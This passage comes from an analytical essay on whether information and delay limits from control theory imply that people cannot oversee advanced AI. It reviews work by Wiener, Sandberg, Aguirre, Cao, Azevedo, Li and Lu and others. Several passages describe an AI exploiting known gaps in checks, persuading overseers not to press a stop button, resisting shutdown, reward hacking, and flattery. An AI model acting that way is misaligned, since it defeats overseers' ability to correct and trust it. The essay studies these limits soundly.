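Delay alone predicts the same figure, so the similarity between the two numbers doesn't show that people lose control because they run out of bits. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, proportional correction fails at a growth rate of 1/0.15, or 6.7 per second, even if the operator sees the error perfectly. Multiplying that rate by 1.44 gives 9.6 bits per second. The figure would be the same for any controller with that delay, including a machine that received a billion bits per second.

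Estimates of human throughput also vary too much to test whether data rate sets the limit. If data rate were the only limit, a person with a throughput of 5 bits per second would lose control at a growth rate of 3.5 per second, and one with 39 bits per second would lose it at 27 per second. In addition, errors become very large when the data rate is close to the theorem's minimum, so an operator who keeps the error small at a growth rate of 6 per second must be using more than the minimum of 8.7 bits per second.

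An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the delay and the data rate independently. If delay sets the limit, adding 0.15 seconds of delay to the display should halve the critical growth rate of an operator whose own delay is 0.15 seconds, and showing the error less precisely should make little difference until the display becomes very coarse. The existing evidence favors delay. Jex and colleagues identified it as the main influence on the critical growth rate, and Allen and colleagues concluded that delays in perception and processing largely determine the limits of human control.

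### How delay and coarse control add up

*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that varied delay and precision separately, though in a task where errors didn't grow by themselves. People used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail scrolling down a screen. In one experiment, the computer delayed the display, limited the steering to a few distinct positions, or did both. Averaged over four people, the error with both the delay and the limited steering was about what adding their separate effects would predict.

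Nakahira and colleagues explain this with a model in which a = 1. If each disturbance has a size of at most 1, the best possible controller has a worst-case error of

T + 1/(2^R − 1)

where T is the delay in time steps and R is the data rate in bits per step. The first term is the error due to delay, and the second is the error due to limited data. With one bit per step, the second term is 1. With three bits, it is only 0.14, so extra bits soon stop helping. Each extra step of delay always adds another 1.

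The two effects no longer simply add up when errors grow by themselves. For a plant with a growth factor a above 1, the same reasoning gives a worst-case error of

(a^T − 1)/(a − 1) + a^T/(2^R − a)

The plant now magnifies the error caused by limited data for as long as the delay lasts. With a = 2 and two bits per step, that error is 0.5 without delay and 4 with a delay of three steps. Disturbances that arrive during those three steps add another 7, for a total of 11. A third bit per step would reduce the total to 8.3, while removing the delay would reduce it to 0.5. The known delay still doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the errors at data rates above the threshold much larger.

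### Fast reflexes and slow planning

Thick nerve fibres carry signals faster than thin ones, but fewer of them fit into a nerve of a given size, so nerves involve a compromise between speed and data rate. Nakahira and colleagues compare two nerves that help to keep the eyes on a target. The vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movement from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres averaging 3 micrometres in diameter, and its reflex moves the eyes after about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve carries far more detail, with about a million fibres averaging 0.6 micrometres, but visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds.

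A mountain biker needs both slow, precise control and fast, rough control. The rider can see a bend coming, so the part of the brain that plans the route can use a slow, precise signal. The rider often notices a bump only after hitting it, and then a quick, rough correction is better than a precise one that comes too late. In Nakahira and colleagues' model, advance warning cancels delay, so if the rider sees a bend 20 time steps before reaching it, a signal that takes 20 steps causes no delay error.

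An example from their model illustrates the benefit of using two kinds of nerve. Suppose that bumps are a tenth as large as the changes in the trail, and that the rider sees the trail 20 steps ahead. Suppose the reflex has 10 steps of delay in addition to the nerve's own, and each extra step of delay in a nerve lets it carry another 0.1 bits per step. The best reflex nerve then has a delay of about 4 steps and carries 0.4 bits per step, while the best planning nerve has a delay of 20 steps and carries 2 bits per step. With these nerves, the worst-case error is about 2.0. If both nerves had to be the same, the best delay would be about 12 steps, and the error would be about 3.0.

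This calculation assumes that each layer can handle its own disturbances without interfering with the other. Nakahira and colleagues tested this by giving people a trail with only bends, one with only bumps, and one with both. The error on the combined trail did not differ significantly from the sum of the errors on the other two, but the correlation between the combined error and that sum was only 0.57, so the layers are at best roughly independent.

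Balancing on one leg also depends on several feedback loops that run at different speeds. With the eyes closed, the inner ear can still guide quick corrections, but balancing is harder because the body has lost the slower but more accurate information from vision.

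## Who has applied the limit to the oversight of AI, and what do they argue?

Experimenters can measure the growth rate at which a pilot or driver loses control. No comparable figure exists for the people who oversee AI systems, whose work can take hours, weeks or years. Most writers who expect overseers to reach a similar limit have therefore argued in words instead of equations. Some argue that people are too slow, and others that they have too few responses for everything an AI system can do.

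### Wiener's warning

In December 1959, Norbert Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that people could lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves. He adapted the lecture for the journal *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

Wiener warned that "the very slowness of our human actions" could nullify people's control of machines, and gave the example of a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand whatever a machine does, but if they need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its task, their criticism comes too late. He also rejected the belief, common at the time, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and that its makers can therefore always step in. Checkers programs already learned from their own games by changing how much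 weight they gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer.

Overseers can also fail because they lack information, even when they have plenty of power. Wiener's comparison is to people with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their body. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not realize they need to use it until it is too late.

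Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. At 10,000 bottles a day, the factory would by then have made about 1.8 million bottles it can't sell. Learning of the problem after three months would have halved the loss. The loss grows only in proportion to the delay, because unsold bottles don't produce more unsold bottles, so the example doesn't show an information threshold. If the loss doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in six months, and finding out three months earlier would cut it to an eighth. An argument that overseers face a threshold holds only if errors multiply like this.

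Wiener advised that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people can't intervene before the action is complete, they should be quite sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. AI researchers now call this problem alignment. His warning is weaker where people can undo what a fast machine has done.

### Systems that outrun their regulators

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restated the problem in terms of feedback in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He describes a regulator that has to track a changing quantity. If the quantity speeds up and the regulator doesn't, the regulator loses track and can suddenly become "worse than useless". If both speed up equally, the regulator tracks the quantity as well as before. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between computation and its controllers a cybernetic gap.

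An empire has such a gap if a province can rebel and build an army before troops arrive from the capital. Faster computing shortens the time for a response and makes reacting easier, so each event sets off the next more readily. In 2013, oil prices jumped when the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Traders who had to react fast did not have time to check what the message meant.

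Sandberg's most extreme case is an AI system that helps build a better one, which then does the same. In 2018 he considered it conjectural whether such a process could become too fast for humans to control. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he distinguishes three speeds. If the process is slow, society has time to deliberate. If it is fast, human decisions don't matter. At speeds in between, people can still use responses prepared in advance.

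The same article contains much of the best reply to the argument from speed. Empires dealt with distant rebellions by giving power to local governors, and governments can impose speed limits, such as deliberate delays on stock exchanges. Fast computation also doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Large machinery responds slowly, and a sensor that takes more readings per second collects less signal in each. Nobody can make a sound decision before the evidence arrives, however quickly they think. The speed gap should therefore be widest in software and financial markets, where actions are electronic, and narrower in a factory or a laboratory.

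### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that people could not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company, so several working weeks pass there every time the executive sleeps. The staff mean well, but they can't wait for answers, so they work around the executive until the company largely runs itself. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic retells the story in issue 435 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025).

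Aguirre uses the analogy to combine three problems: limited information, the difference in speed, and diverging goals. The difference in speed alone does not determine whether the executive loses control. If the executive sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass in the company. The table shows how much a problem grows in that time.

| The problem doubles every | Doubling time as the executive experiences it | Growth during the night |
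|---|---|---|
| year | 7.3 days | 3 percent |
| month | 14 hours | 1.5-fold |
| week | 3.4 hours | 5-fold |
| day | 29 minutes | 100,000-fold |

The executive is 50 times slower than the company in every row. The company would easily survive the executive's nights if its problems doubled once a year, but not if they doubled every day. Applying the analogy to AI therefore requires knowing how fast errors grow as well as how fast the system runs.

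Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive". He adds that several problems Aguirre and others warned about have already appeared in real AI systems, such as misaligned goals and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored), and he asks why their further predictions should be wrong. These problems are good evidence that an AI system's goals can diverge from its overseer's, but they don't show how fast errors grow while the overseer isn't looking.

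Aguirre also relies on a definition of meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people could not do all of this with superintelligence, citing results from control theory and computer science and evidence that existing systems deceive people and resist shutdown.

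He argues that control would be a contest against an opponent who is faster and a better strategist. This affects how much information an overseer needs. If a check misses one type of fault in a hundred, and all types are equally common, it lets through 1 percent of accidental faults. But an AI system that knew of the gap and wanted to evade the check could use the gap for every harmful action. How well a check catches accidental faults therefore doesn't show how well it would work against such a system.

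Aguirre also argues that a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be beyond meaningful control, because its thinking would be too fast, complex and deep for people to follow. Whether this is right depends on what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A delivery company is in control by this definition if its parcels arrive on time, even though its drivers do the driving. A slow executive with a faithful staff is also in control, provided that the staff will accept new goals. By Aguirre's definition the executive is not in control, because he or she can't follow the staff's decisions or override them in time. If the staff may be unfaithful, however, the disagreement is no longer about definitions, because the executive needs a way to find out whether they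 are and has little time to do it.

### Delegating and waiting

An overseer could use automatic monitors to check an AI system, much as the X-29's pilot relied on an automatic inner loop. The aircraft's engineers had designed that loop and knew the rule it followed. The slow executive, by contrast, has delegated the fast decisions to the staff without being sure that they share the executive's goals. An overseer who relies on a second AI system to watch the first needs a reason to trust it comparable to the engineers' knowledge of the loop.

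Another reply is that an AI system, unlike a stick being balanced, can stop after each step until a person approves the next one. The overseer then has to keep up with the errors made per step, regardless of how fast the system works between approvals. Suppose a task takes 100 steps of one second each and an approval takes five minutes. With an approval at every step, the task takes more than eight hours instead of 100 seconds. With two approvals, one after every 50 steps, it takes about 12 minutes, but an error can grow for 50 steps before anyone sees it.

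Waiting is therefore possible, but it has serious drawbacks, and competition may make them too great to accept. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. If safety work slows a team down, the race tends to produce unsafe AI. He adds that fast systems have an incentive to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with people, just as Aguirre's staff do. This is a strong reason to expect that people will give up control, but it concerns their incentives, not what a controller could achieve. A pause also doesn't stop what the system has already set off, such as a market panic or a computer worm.

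Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) includes a speed limit in its example of an international agreement, which would cap AI systems at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per second when running. It would also cap training at 10²⁷ operations in total. For systems that act on their own, he wants guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields, with a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote, engineers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs, but he expected AI to extend this to much more complex ones.

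*Control Inversion* allows that people might, in theory, build a controlled superintelligence from formally verified systems, with extreme care and gradual increases in capability. Aguirre thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. He therefore concludes that people will fail to control superintelligence on the present course, which is weaker than a proof that no controller could succeed.

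### What an overseer has to match

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reached a similar conclusion without relying on speed alone. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gathers arguments and evidence from several fields to show that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He points out that nobody has formally proved that control is possible. This puts the burden of proof on AI developers, which is reasonable for a dangerous technology, but the lack of such a proof does not show that control is impossible.

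People discussing AI safety online often use Ashby's law to argue for such limits. Under this law, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows. A highly capable AI system can take far more actions than its overseers have responses, so it seems to follow that they can't control it.

This reasoning relies on the wrong measure of variety. A language model that writes an answer of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers, a variety of about 16,600 bits. An overseer who wanted to determine the exact wording would need as much variety as the model. But an overseer who only wants to keep instructions for making a poison from reaching the user needs just two responses, releasing the answer or withholding it, because withholding has the same result for every dangerous answer.

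An overseer therefore needs enough variety to deal with whatever threatens a chosen outcome, and those threats may be a small part of what the AI system can do. Chin and colleagues apply the law this way, defining disturbances as the parts of the environment that get in the way of someone's goals. To keep an office within two degrees of 20°C, for example, a heating and cooling system must be able to counteract the weather outside, but it doesn't need a separate response to every kind of weather.

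The variety of an AI system has no definite value until someone chooses which outcomes matter. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, makes a related complaint when he calls applications of the law to institutions and whole nations "more art than science". The same objection applies to an argument that compares the variety of an AI model with that of its overseers without stating what each is choosing between.

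An overseer who needs only two responses still has to choose the right one, which can be hard. "Release" and "withhold" differ by a single bit, but an expert may need weeks to find out whether a long computer program contains a hidden flaw. Ashby's law covers the number of available responses but not the work of choosing between them. A better version of the argument from variety would be that overseers have enough responses but can't tell which one a situation calls for. Wiener made the same point with his comparison to ataxia.

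Chin and colleagues also argue that an overseer's variety depends on more than the number of available responses, including how much force the overseer has, how often it can intervene, and whether its way of making decisions lets it use these powers fully. For example, a committee that could respond to a problem in ten ways would have about 3.3 bits of variety, but if it only ever agrees on two of them, it has one bit in practice.

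AI can change both sides of this comparison. People who rely on it may lose skills, and a company may dismiss staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. Both then have fewer possible responses. AI can also give people more to respond to, by flooding courts with fake evidence or journals with fake papers. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, and that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence. People could recover in these examples by adding filters or hiring staff, so the examples are good evidence that AI can overload institutions but weak evidence that people could not control a superintelligent system.

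### The stop button

A stop button has only two settings, but it can work against many disturbances. If stopping an AI system leads to the same safe outcome whatever the system was doing, the overseer doesn't need a separate response to each thing it might do. A tortoise's shell protects the tortoise in much the same way, but a stop button also requires someone to decide when to use it.

That decision takes information, which has to arrive in time. Suppose an AI system's mistakes cost a company $1,000 at first, the loss doubles every day, and the company can survive a loss of $1 million. The company has just under ten days to press the button. A weekly review would catch the problem at a loss of no more than $128,000, while a monthly one could come far too late, even though the button works equally well in both cases. The button also has to be ready for use. Wiener retells the story of the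 sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't stop it. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

Stock exchanges have automated this decision with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices or volumes cross a set threshold. Sandberg argues that such a trigger must respond to every dangerous event and to nothing else, or it will produce false alarms or a false sense of security. A circuit breaker that measures trading volume, for example, could miss a change in how prices move together, which may be the real sign of danger.

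Stopping a system must also be safe. An office heating system can be off for an hour without harm, but switching off the X-29's inner loop in flight would have destroyed the aircraft. If a hospital or a power grid came to depend on an AI system, its overseers would need a way to run the hospital or grid without it, which would take far more variety than pressing a stop button.

An AI system might also prevent its overseers from using the button, for example by persuading them that nothing is wrong. The threats to the chosen outcome then include everything the system could do to keep running, and two responses may no longer be enough. Developers could avoid this contest by building a system that doesn't resist. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it follows its overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define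 one version, shutdown instructability. They prove that a system that meets the definition shuts down when appropriate, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. This gives developers a target, but they must still find out whether a particular system meets it.

### A limit in degree

Ashby's law on its own limits only the degree of control, because the errors in his game don't grow. Yampolskiy likewise claims that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. Neither the law nor his claim rules out control that people would find good enough. Chin and colleagues add that control has levels. Someone who loses control of a minor matter may keep control of a more important one, and one group may control a situation while another has lost control of it.

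Proving that control is impossible also requires showing that errors multiply faster than the overseer can correct them. An AI system that improves itself, copies itself or uses its influence to gain more influence could cause such errors. Aguirre argues that even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. If he is right, oversight could fail completely once an overseer falls too far behind. If errors instead mostly stay the same size or fade, oversight would get gradually worse as AI systems become more capable. The outcome depends on how fast errors grow in particular systems, which the laws of cybernetics don't determine.

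A limit that only reduces how much control people have can still be dangerous. If an overseer stops 99.9 percent of harmful actions and its failures are independent, an AI system that attempts 1,000 such actions has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. People can tolerate that risk if they can repair the damage. But if a single success would be irreversible, they would need nearly complete control, and the claim that complete control is impossible would matter a great deal.

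### Control and oversight

Many of these arguments use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. David Manheim and Aidan Homewood separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025). They define control as operational measures, put in place before an AI system is used or applied while it runs, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight is either policy and governance or review after the fact. It detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to improve. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control, as when an alarm alerts a person who can step in.

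The argument from speed applies to human intervention during operation, but not to limits set beforehand, or to later review if the damage is repairable. A car's fuel injection system works far too fast for anyone to supervise, yet engineers control it reliably because they define its limits in advance and build them into the machine. Two of Aguirre's five requirements, emergency shutdown and overriding decisions, depend on speed, but boundaries on behavior don't if engineers can build them in.

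Variety causes more trouble for limits set in advance, because designers have to foresee the situations where those limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood note that control theory assumes a known system and enough feedback. They consider it impossible to design controls that limit an AI system's failures if its surroundings change or nobody has restricted what it can do. Aviation authorities avoid the problem by specifying the altitudes, speeds and weather in which pilots may use an automatic flight system, but a general-purpose AI system has no such list.

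| When people act | What they can do | What limits them most |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Set boundaries, build in automatic responses | Foreseeing what could go wrong |
| During use | Watch, override, stop | Speed and attention |
| After use | Review, repair, compensate, change the rules | Understanding what happened, damage that is irreversible |

Understanding also matters while a system runs. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, a person can watch every change and still have no useful control, because even the program's developers often can't tell what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood suggest tests or formal guarantees for such cases. They argue that a person who approves decisions they can't judge adds only a "veneer of human oversight".

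Slowing the system down would help this person only if they lacked time. Manheim and Homewood make a similar distinction about reviews after the fact. A further review may find a mistake that reviewers missed through carelessness, but it won't help if they don't understand the system well enough to recognize that type of failure. In that case they need better information about the system, as a driver needs a speedometer to judge speed more accurately than by eye.

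## Can the theorem be carried over to AI oversight formally?

A formal version of the argument needs a state, a rate at which errors in that state grow, and a rate at which the overseer learns about them. Several authors have formalized parts of this. Some of their models include an unstable plant, so an overseer with too little information loses control. Others only limit how well people can teach or check an AI system, so an overseer with too little information makes more mistakes, but the errors don't keep growing.

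### AI as the controller that fails

Rodrick Wallace, of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, has applied the data-rate theorem to a wide range of systems that must choose between actions in real time. His *Innate and Adaptive Regulation of Cognition* lists machine intelligence, gene expression and immune function among phenomena that are inherently unstable and need strict regulation. In much of his work on machines, the AI is the controller and the world around it is the unstable plant.

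Traffic is his clearest case. Wallace (2016), in *Canonical instabilities of autonomous vehicle systems*, treats self-driving cars and the network that coordinates them as the controller, and the road with its traffic as the plant. In place of the theorem's sum over unstable eigenvalues, Wallace puts f(ρ)·α₀, where ρ is the number of vehicles per mile, f is some increasing function and α₀ is a constant for the road network. He then approximates both f and the supply of control information by straight lines, so the condition for stability becomes

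(κ₁ρ + κ₂) / (κ₃ρ + κ₄) > α₀

If the left side falls as traffic gets denser, control fails above some critical density. Wallace compares this with data from a street in Rome, where traffic flow became irregular at about 40 vehicles per mile. But he gives no measured values for the constants, and one could choose values to fit almost any street. With κ₁ = κ₃ = 1, κ₂ = 100 and κ₄ = 10, control fails at 40 vehicles per mile if α₀ is 2.8, and at 80 if α₀ is 2. Wallace takes the threshold from the theorem but assumes how the instability depends on traffic.

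He also argues that a controller can satisfy the theorem and still fail at its job. With too little control information, it may settle into a few crude responses, like an armed drone that treats every possible target as an enemy. This matters for oversight because a system can be mathematically stable while doing something nobody wants.

Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait (2022), in *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition*, tried to derive the data-rate theorem in a new way that would cover living and thinking systems. Their central quantity is the distortion D, the average gap between what a controller orders and what happens. They treat information as a form of energy and borrow a rule from thermodynamics for how D changes, a step they describe as "formal legerdemain". For a channel with bell-curve noise, the result is

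rate of change of D = μ/(2·ln 2·D) − M

where μ is a constant and M is the strength of control, which they assume rises with the rate of control information.

Without control, D in this equation grows with the square root of time, so it doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples. With any positive amount of control, D settles at a fixed level, and halving M only doubles that level. This version therefore has no threshold unless someone sets a maximum acceptable distortion. A threshold appears when they add random fluctuations whose size is proportional to D. The average of D² can then hold steady only if M is at least Ω·√(μ/ln 2), where Ω is the strength of the fluctuations. The runaway growth comes entirely from this added term, which they did not derive from the behavior of any AI system.

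A referee asked why M should depend on control information in such a simple way. Wallace and colleagues replied with the example of a driver who sees a pothole and wrenches the wheel, so that the force on the wheel reveals how much the driver saw. That simple dependence is a reasonable assumption for a driver but a weaker one for an overseer, who may learn a great deal about an AI system without being able to change it.

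Wallace's later paper *Still No Free Lunch* (2025) comes closer to oversight. He pairs each decision-making module of a system with a regulator and calculates how the demand for resources grows with the number of modules n. Under one of the probability distributions he considers, an index of this demand rises with the natural logarithm of n. The index is 2.3 for ten modules and rises only to 3.0 when ten regulators are added, so regulation requires few extra resources in this model. Enough noise and delay still destabilize the paired system, however. Wallace concludes that AI in charge of nuclear command would shift and hide the ways it can fail, even with very strict regulators.

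He acknowledges that he has done little validation, regards the thresholds as predictions to test, and says that the results may not hold against adversaries or in rapidly changing conditions without further proof. These limitations are hard to reconcile with his earlier claim, in *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction* (Wallace, 2022), that no modification of current or future AI could make it immune to failure against sophisticated adversaries in the confusion of war. That claim is also weak, because few human armies would be immune either.

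In *Beyond Index Hacking* (2026), Wallace complains that AI safety has plenty of theory and measurement but almost nothing connecting them. He proposes treating two interacting agents as a pair governed by the data-rate theorem. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own models, whose constants still lack measured values.

### Human feedback as a narrow channel

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, for example by asking people which of two answers is better. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person who gives such feedback as a noisy link with two stages. What the person wants, U, first becomes an internal judgment, H, which the person then expresses as feedback, Y. The AI system receives only Y and the context. The information that gets through can't exceed the capacity of the narrower stage, which Cao expects is usually the first.

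To find the least possible error, Cao imagines that the person has one of M equally likely wishes, each of which calls for a different action. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and any other has a loss of at least ε + Δ. With the capacity C in bits, the average loss is then at least

(ε + Δ)·(1 − (C + 1)/log₂M)

whenever this is positive. Suppose there are 1,024 possible wishes, a right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. Feedback that carries four bits leaves an average loss of at least 0.5. To get the loss down to 0.1, the feedback must carry at least eight bits. With about a million possible wishes it must carry 17. The required capacity therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of wishes, which Cao uses as a measure of how complex human values are.

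The bound follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that sets a minimum error rate for guesses made with limited information. Cao emphasizes that more training examples don't lower the bound. This is because each example in the model has a new wish and only one piece of feedback about it. If the wish stays the same and the person can answer several questions about it, the information adds up. In the example with 1,024 wishes, a single yes-or-no answer leaves a loss of at least 0.8, but the answers to ten well-chosen questions identify the wish exactly.

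Cao also gives an upper bound on the loss that depends on the same capacity. It equals the loss on the training examples plus a term for how much the system has learned from them. Substituting the capacity for the amount learned makes this term at least √(C/2), however many examples there are, where C is the capacity in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Once the capacity reaches about 2.9 bits, this term alone is at least 1, the largest possible loss, so the upper bound rules nothing out and only the lower bound is useful.

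Cao suggests that once a system has extracted all the useful information from feedback, further training fits it to the quirks of the people who gave the feedback. That would help explain why models flatter their users and exploit flaws in how people score them. The explanation is plausible, but the bound doesn't show that it is right.

Cao describes this as a static view. Nothing changes between one judgment and the next, and an error in one case has no effect on later cases. The model therefore describes a limit on how well a system can learn what people want, but does not cover whether they can keep the system stable afterwards.

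### Review as a choice of channel

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models the checking of work that people have delegated to AI. For each task, an overseer either reviews the result or lets it through. Azevedo treats this as a choice between a noisy link and a cleaner, more expensive one. If the overseer reviews a fraction B of tasks, the capacity in bits per task is

(1 − B)·(1 − h(e₀)) + B·(1 − h(e₁))

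where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with review, and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose the AI gets 20 percent of tasks wrong and review catches 70 percent of those errors, which leaves 6 percent. An unreviewed task carries 0.28 bits and a reviewed one 0.67, so reviewing half of them gives 0.48 bits per task.

Azevedo proves that this is a capacity in Shannon's sense. The proof assumes that the overseer picks tasks for review at random, that a log records which ones, and that errors are independent. To come close to the limit, the designer would also have to spread each instruction across a long block of tasks, as Shannon's codes do with messages, and few workplaces assign work that way.

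Azevedo's simpler formula for quality is more practical. If the AI gets 55 percent of tasks right and review catches 65 percent of the errors, the share of correct results is 55 percent without review, 70 percent with half the tasks reviewed and 84 percent with all of them reviewed. To reach 80 percent, the overseer must review at least 85 percent of tasks. A target of 90 percent is out of reach even with full review. Azevedo calls the 85 percent a threshold, which it is for meeting the target, but quality declines only gradually below it. If the overseer reviews 80 percent of tasks, 78 percent of all results are correct.

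Quality can also decline with time. Azevedo assumes it drifts down at a steady rate, and divides the available margin by this rate to find how long the system can run before people must step in. In a partly reconstructed example of software development, the margin is 0.064 and the drift is 0.012 per unit of time, which gives 5.3 units. If people return after twice that time, the decline has only doubled, as in Wiener's bottle factory, and quality is 0.064 below the target.

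The other quantity that changes in the model is the AI's recorded success rate, which returns to a fixed level by itself after a disturbance, so Azevedo's model has no unstable mode. Azevedo adds that the simulated agents don't adapt to the reviewer and the validation is synthetic.

Azevedo warns of masking, in which better reviewing hides a decline in the AI's performance. This matters for any theory of oversight. Suppose the AI gets 67 percent of tasks right and reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, so that 90 percent of the final results are correct. If the AI's success rate falls to 50 percent and reviewers respond by catching 80 percent of the errors, the final figure is still 90 percent. A manager who sees only the final figure gets no information about the decline, however often the figure is reported.

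### A tipping point for supervision

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, ask whether supervision can keep itself going. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters which long-run outcomes are possible. In their model, a gate can block an AI system's actions. The gate holds only if overseers can distinguish at least as many kinds of behavior as the system shows, a requirement they take from Ashby's law. In bits, the requirement is

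V = log₂(1 + M·S)

where M is the number of kinds of task within the system's scope and S is its capability, from 0 to 1.

Overseers build up their ability to distinguish behaviors through investment and lose it as staff leave, standards slip and developers change the model. Li and Lu add a further loss, erosion, which begins when this ability falls below V. In an invented example, V is 10 bits, overseers gain 1.2 bits a month from training and tools, and they lose 10 percent of their ability each month. Their ability settles at 12 bits, so the gate keeps working. If a wave of resignations takes it below 10 bits and erosion raises the monthly loss to 20 percent, it settles at 6 bits. Getting back above 10 bits then requires a gain of more than two bits a month, although one bit a month would have been enough to keep the gate working before the resignations.

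Crossing this threshold once can cause lasting damage, but it differs from the threshold in the data-rate theorem. Li and Lu write that loss of control is "not an instability but a fall onto a second attractor", meaning another level at which the system settles. Small deviations near the tipping point between the two levels grow only until the system reaches one of them, whereas in the plant with a = 2 they grow without limit.

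The tipping point follows mathematically from the erosion term, and the more abruptly erosion sets in, the weaker it can be and still produce a tipping point. But Li and Lu assume the term and give only weak evidence for it. They cite the finding that training a language model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in many others. That finding is about the system being supervised, not the supervisors, whom erosion is supposed to affect.

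Li and Lu also conclude that the maximum cost of supervision grows with a system's scope and not with its capability. By their formula, going from a thousand kinds of task to a million only doubles the cost. Capability does not affect the maximum because they define S so that it can never exceed 1. A system that discovers new kinds of action would increase M, whatever its developers intended. Li and Lu acknowledge that real audit costs rise as a power of scope, which is faster than the logarithm in their formula, so the formula will underestimate the cost of supervising very broad systems. They also assume that the productivity of oversight stays constant. They say that overseers might keep up indefinitely if AI tools made them more productive as the supervised systems improved.

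A separate model in their appendix is closer to the data-rate theorem. It describes a network in which each part influences others, and a gate that holds some parts within fixed limits. Small deviations in the remaining parts stay bounded if

s < 1

where s is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of the uncovered parts taken by themselves. This is the data-rate theorem's condition for a controller that receives no information about those parts, since only a plant without unstable modes can do without it.

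The appendix also shows that a gate can destabilize a network that was stable before anyone intervened. In some networks, one part keeps another stable by pushing back against it, so if a gate freezes the first part, the second can become unstable. Li and Lu found this in 10 of 4,000 simulated cases. An overseer who restricts part of a system therefore has to know what that part was doing for the rest. Li and Lu tested the network model mainly on random networks and small deviations, and they say they have not verified any of their claims about control on a real system.

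### Which models contain an unstable plant

The models differ most in what they assume about an error that nobody corrects.

| Model | An error that nobody corrects | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, traffic | grows, faster in dense traffic | control fails |
| *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition*, without fluctuations | grows with the square root of time | there is no limit |
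| The same model, with fluctuations proportional to the error | its average square grows exponentially | control fails |
| Cao | affects only one case | some loss is unavoidable |
| Azevedo | stays, or adds to a steady decline | quality misses the target |
| Li and Lu, gate | can push supervision past a tipping point | supervision settles at a lower level |
| Li and Lu, network | grows if s is above 1 | small deviations run away |

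Only the rows with runaway growth have a stability threshold like the one in the data-rate theorem. None of these papers measures how fast errors multiply in a working AI system. Applying the theorem to oversight therefore requires checking each of its conditions.

### What is the state?

An engineer can list the numbers that determine how a stick or an aircraft will move, but an overseer of an AI can define the state in several ways. It could be the model's internal parameters, the contents of the computers it works on, the balance of an account it manages, or the opinions of the people it talks to. Each choice gives a different system to control, with different unstable modes. For example, a coding assistant whose parameters never change may be stable if the state is its parameters, even while the faults it leaves in a program multiply.

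The theorem also requires sensors that can detect every unstable mode. Suppose a plant has two independent quantities, one that doubles at each step and one that stays constant, and the overseer's reports cover only the second. A million bits per step about the second quantity can't stabilize the first. Masking can have the same effect, because reports on corrected results may show nothing about what is happening to the AI's own work. If an AI system's goals affect nothing that people observe until it acts on them, the overseer lacks a necessary sensor, and a faster flow of reports won't help.

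Complexity is separate from visibility. Cao's bound, Li and Lu's gate, and many informal arguments all require more information as the number of possibilities grows, but the data-rate theorem does not.

### Illustration: a thousand variables and one unstable mode

Suppose a plant has 1,000 state variables and 1,000 modes. In 999 of these modes, an error shrinks to 90 percent of its size at each step, and in the remaining one it grows by a factor of 1.5. The example is invented and doesn't describe any real AI system.

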